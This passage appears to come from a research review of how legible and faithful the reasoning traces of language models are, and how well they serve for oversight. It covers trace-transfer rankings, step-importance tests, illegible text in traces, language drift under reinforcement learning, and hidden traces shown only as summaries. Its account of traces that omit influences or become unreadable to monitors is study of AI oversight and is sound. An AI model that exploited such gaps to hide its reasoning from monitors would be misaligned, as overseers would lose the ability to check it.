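| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 7 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
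| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 7 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

Long, repetitive traces tended to help the small models most. The measure partly explains this, because half of a long trace contains more text than half of a short one. But the ranking stayed fairly similar after the researchers corrected for length (a correlation of 0.73).

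Roytburg and colleagues also conclude that more accurate models write less useful traces, and report a correlation of −0.39, but the evidence is weak. The ranks in the table give a correlation of only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with 12 models. Two of the four most accurate models also rank first and third for first-order transfer.

Transfer utility seems to matter for oversight, at least in mathematics. When a small model checked traces for errors, its judgments that a trace was wrong were more reliable for the models with higher first-order utility. The correlation was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. Clear steps are of limited help to a reader who doesn't know the facts they rely on, and on the science questions the benefit disappeared after correcting for length.

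### Judged importance and actual importance

None of these measures tests whether readers can tell which steps mattered to the model. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. In one example, a reasoning model working on a geometry problem twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, first in setting up the problem and later in the coordinates of point A. The two sentences look equally important. The first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, but the second led it to a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

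To measure such effects, the researchers cut a trace before each step and had the model finish it 50 times. V is the share of these attempts that reach the original answer, and Q is the same share when the cut comes just after the step. The step's importance is its advantage:

A = Q − V

In the example, the second suspicion has an advantage of 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. With 50 attempts, an estimate near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a long trace would contain many jumps that are only noise. The researchers therefore looked for lasting shifts, and called a step consequential if it was at least 95% likely to have changed the chance by more than 10 points.

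They applied this to 1,800 answers to math problems from each of three small Qwen3 models with thinking mode off, and to a smaller set with thinking mode on. Four language models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, then read traces and rated the advantage of each step from −1 to 1. The researchers also trained versions of these four models, which they call critics, on the measured values.

Only about 2% of the steps in the main test were consequential, so Du and colleagues scored each judge by how well it ranked those steps above the rest, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would score about 0.02, and even a perfect judge would score below 1 because the measurements are noisy. They estimated a realistic maximum by using half of the attempts to predict the labels from the other half.

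| | Traces with right answers | Traces with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Trained critics | 0.065–0.10 | 0.18–0.32 |
| Realistic maximum | 0.51–0.64 | about 0.6 |

The untrained judges did worse. The best scored about a ninth of the maximum on the main test and a sixth on a new set of problems. Larger critics were hardly better than small ones. Of the 0.5% of steps that the critics rated most important in the main test, 55% to 60% were consequential when the answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% when it was right. Wrong answers may be easier to judge partly because the decisive step is often the one that states the answer.

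This is good evidence that a judge can't find the turning points of a successful solution by reading it. It is weaker evidence that the judges misunderstood the reasoning, because advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the judges can't see. In the shop problem, "half of 80 is 40" is essential to the solution, but if the model almost always gets past that point correctly, the step has an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a step can be logically necessary and have no advantage. A judge that picked out the logically necessary steps would score badly on this test.

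People did poorly on a related test. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on school-level word problems. In each of 50 questions, participants saw one marked sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. The researchers had found the correct answer by deleting each sentence and letting the model continue. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none scored above 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right 40% of the time.

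One of the questions shows why this result needs careful interpretation. A runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model opened its next sentence differently. Deleting the more obvious choice, the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, changed nothing, presumably because the problem also gave the length. The participants may have understood the arithmetic and still failed to predict the model's phrasing. Even so, they could not reliably tell which words influenced the model's output, and a fluent trace can easily give readers the impression that they can.

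### Traces that are hard to read but still useful

The reverse also happens. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) reproduce part of GPT-5's reasoning that came to light during an evaluation by METR, an independent evaluator. The excerpt includes the line "Ear illusions" and stray quotation marks before "Now final code steps". They also describe Jose's 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which found apparently nonsensical passages in otherwise valid traces. Removing them considerably harmed performance.

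This suggests that the models were using text that people can't read. But as in other deletion tests, removing a passage also shortens the trace and leaves the model with text it would not have written. Replacing the passages with filler of the same length would help separate these effects.

Such passages were rare or absent in the traces that Emmons and colleagues scored, none of which got less than 2 out of 4 for legibility. Those traces all came from five models answering benchmark questions correctly, so such passages could be more common in other models or in longer tasks.

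A trace that mixes languages is a milder case, since a bilingual reader could follow it. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that making a model reason only in Chinese lowered its accuracy by 5.6 points on one set of mathematical problems but raised it on another. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) found that restricting models to Latin or Chinese script notably improved accuracy. Making a trace more consistent therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy.

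Sullivan and Koller argue that some cost is unavoidable. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers puts no pressure on the trace to remain ordinary language. They define language drift as the divergence between what people would write and what the model π writes:

drift = D_KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ), averaged over prompts x

P is the distribution of human text, z is the trace and y is the answer. The paper proves that any fixed limit on this drift also limits the reward a model can earn. It infers from this that developers can't improve monitorability without harming performance.

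The inference doesn't follow, because drift is measured over the answer as well as the trace. Suppose people solve the shop problem correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the traces they would write but gives the correct answer (45) 99.9% of the time. Its drift is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001), or about 0.37. If it answers 45 all but once in a million times, the drift rises to about 1.06. The drift keeps growing as the model becomes more reliable, even though the traces remain equally readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can produce the drift in their theorem, but still count it as language drift.

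In a more informative experiment, they trained three small models on school-level mathematics, either with reinforcement learning or by having them imitate written solutions. They then gave other models part of each trace, without the question, and had them predict the answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, there was almost no difference. The researchers conclude that drift arises when a model has to learn something new. This is plausible, but Qwen is the only one of the three models that provides the contrast.

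Pressure to be brief may have a similar effect. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) studied ordinary output, not traces. They found that frontier models overuse constructions known to slow readers down, such as rare word combinations and clauses with optional words left out. Training a model with a length penalty pushed it toward these constructions. A shorter trace can therefore take more effort to understand.

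### The trace as working state

If a trace is a place to store intermediate results, like the whiteboard in *State over Tokens*, we would expect text that is useful but illegible. Levy and colleagues argue in that paper that all traces should be seen this way, and that a trace explains an answer no better than a list of Catalan numbers explains the next number in the sequence.

Their paper contains no experiments, but hint tests confirm their view's prediction that traces will leave out influences on the answer. The view also allows for a private code, but most of the evidence, including Lanham and colleagues' paraphrasing test, is against this. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, found that one model's trace often leads other models to the same answer. This also suggests that the words have their ordinary meaning, but less strongly than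 the paraphrasing test does, because models with similar training could share an unusual way of reading text.

Levy and colleagues suggest that, after training on vast amounts of human text, a model may store information most easily in words that keep their usual meanings. Further training could weaken this tendency. In Sullivan and Koller's experiment, copies of Llama and Gemma trained separately with reinforcement learning were worse at following one another's traces than copies trained on written solutions were.

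A trace can also be both state and explanation. "60, then 50, then 45" stores the number needed for the next day and shows the reader how the stock changed. It doesn't show how the model halved each number, so the working-state view is right about that. But calling most current traces state rather than explanation is an overstatement.

### Reading prose and reading code

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard execution, in which software runs a program, from soft execution, in which another model continues a written trace. An interpreter gives the same result every time, but two models may reach different answers from the same unfinished trace.

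This makes a program easier to check. Someone who doubts the shop program can run it, print the stock after each day, or change the 80 to 100. The reader can also see whether the program merely prints an answer the model worked out earlier, whereas prose written to justify a settled answer looks like any other prose.

But the program doesn't explain its design. The line `loaves // 2` halves the current stock, without saying why it doesn't use half of the original 80. It also rounds down, which makes no difference for three days but gives 42 loaves instead of 42.5 on the fourth. The reader can't tell whether the model meant to rule out half loaves or just chose a familiar operator. In prose, the model would have had to write what half of 45 is, and the problem would have been easier to notice.

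Prose is more likely to state how the model interpreted the question, although the reader then has to check each calculation.

### Training a model to write for several readers

Sivakumaran and colleagues also used soft execution to train models. In their method, REMUL, a "speaker" model writes a trace, and the software cuts it off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three different "listener" models continue from each point. The speaker's reward is the number of listener answers that match its own:

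r = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[aᵢⱼ = a]

Here a is the speaker's answer and aᵢⱼ is listener i's answer from cutting point j, so the reward runs from 0 to 9. The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, and training on it alone lowered accuracy. The researchers therefore trained the model separately on correct answers, changing only how it predicts the answer, not the trace.

The table gives Qwen3-14B's averages over four sets of reasoning problems. The truncation score is higher if the model needs more of its trace to answer correctly.

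| Training | Accuracy | Hint mentioned after a switch | Truncation score | Legibility rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 93.2 |
| Listeners only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 94.7 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 91.1 |
| Both in a single reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 93.2 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 94.1 |

REMUL improved all four averages, but the gains are small and the tables give no margins of error. The hint figures also come from a keyword search, so they may be too high.

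A speaker could earn the reward by stating its answer in the first line, since the listeners would copy it. That would lower the truncation score, but the score rose on three of the four sets, so this probably wasn't the main effect. When the listeners were three copies of the speaker's own model instead of different models, accuracy still improved, but most of the gain in hint mentions disappeared.

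Sivakumaran and colleagues call a trace faithful if it leads a listener to the speaker's conclusion. That property is closer to legibility, since a good lecture can lead every student to a result without describing how the lecturer found it. The higher truncation score is better evidence that the model came to depend more on what it wrote.

### When users see only a summary

Outsiders can't apply most of these measures to the leading closed models. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash because the developers provide only summaries of the traces. Emmons and colleagues could score Gemini 2.5's internal traces because they work at Google DeepMind.

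A summary can remove repetition, backtracking and gibberish, so it may be much easier to read than the trace. According to Sullivan and Koller, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found illegible text in the hidden traces of frontier models. A user who saw only a summary could not tell that the text was there.

Editing a summary doesn't test whether the answer depends on the trace, because the model didn't work from the summary. Hint tests also become ambiguous. If the summary doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer, an outsider can't tell whether the hint was missing from the trace or was dropped in summarising.
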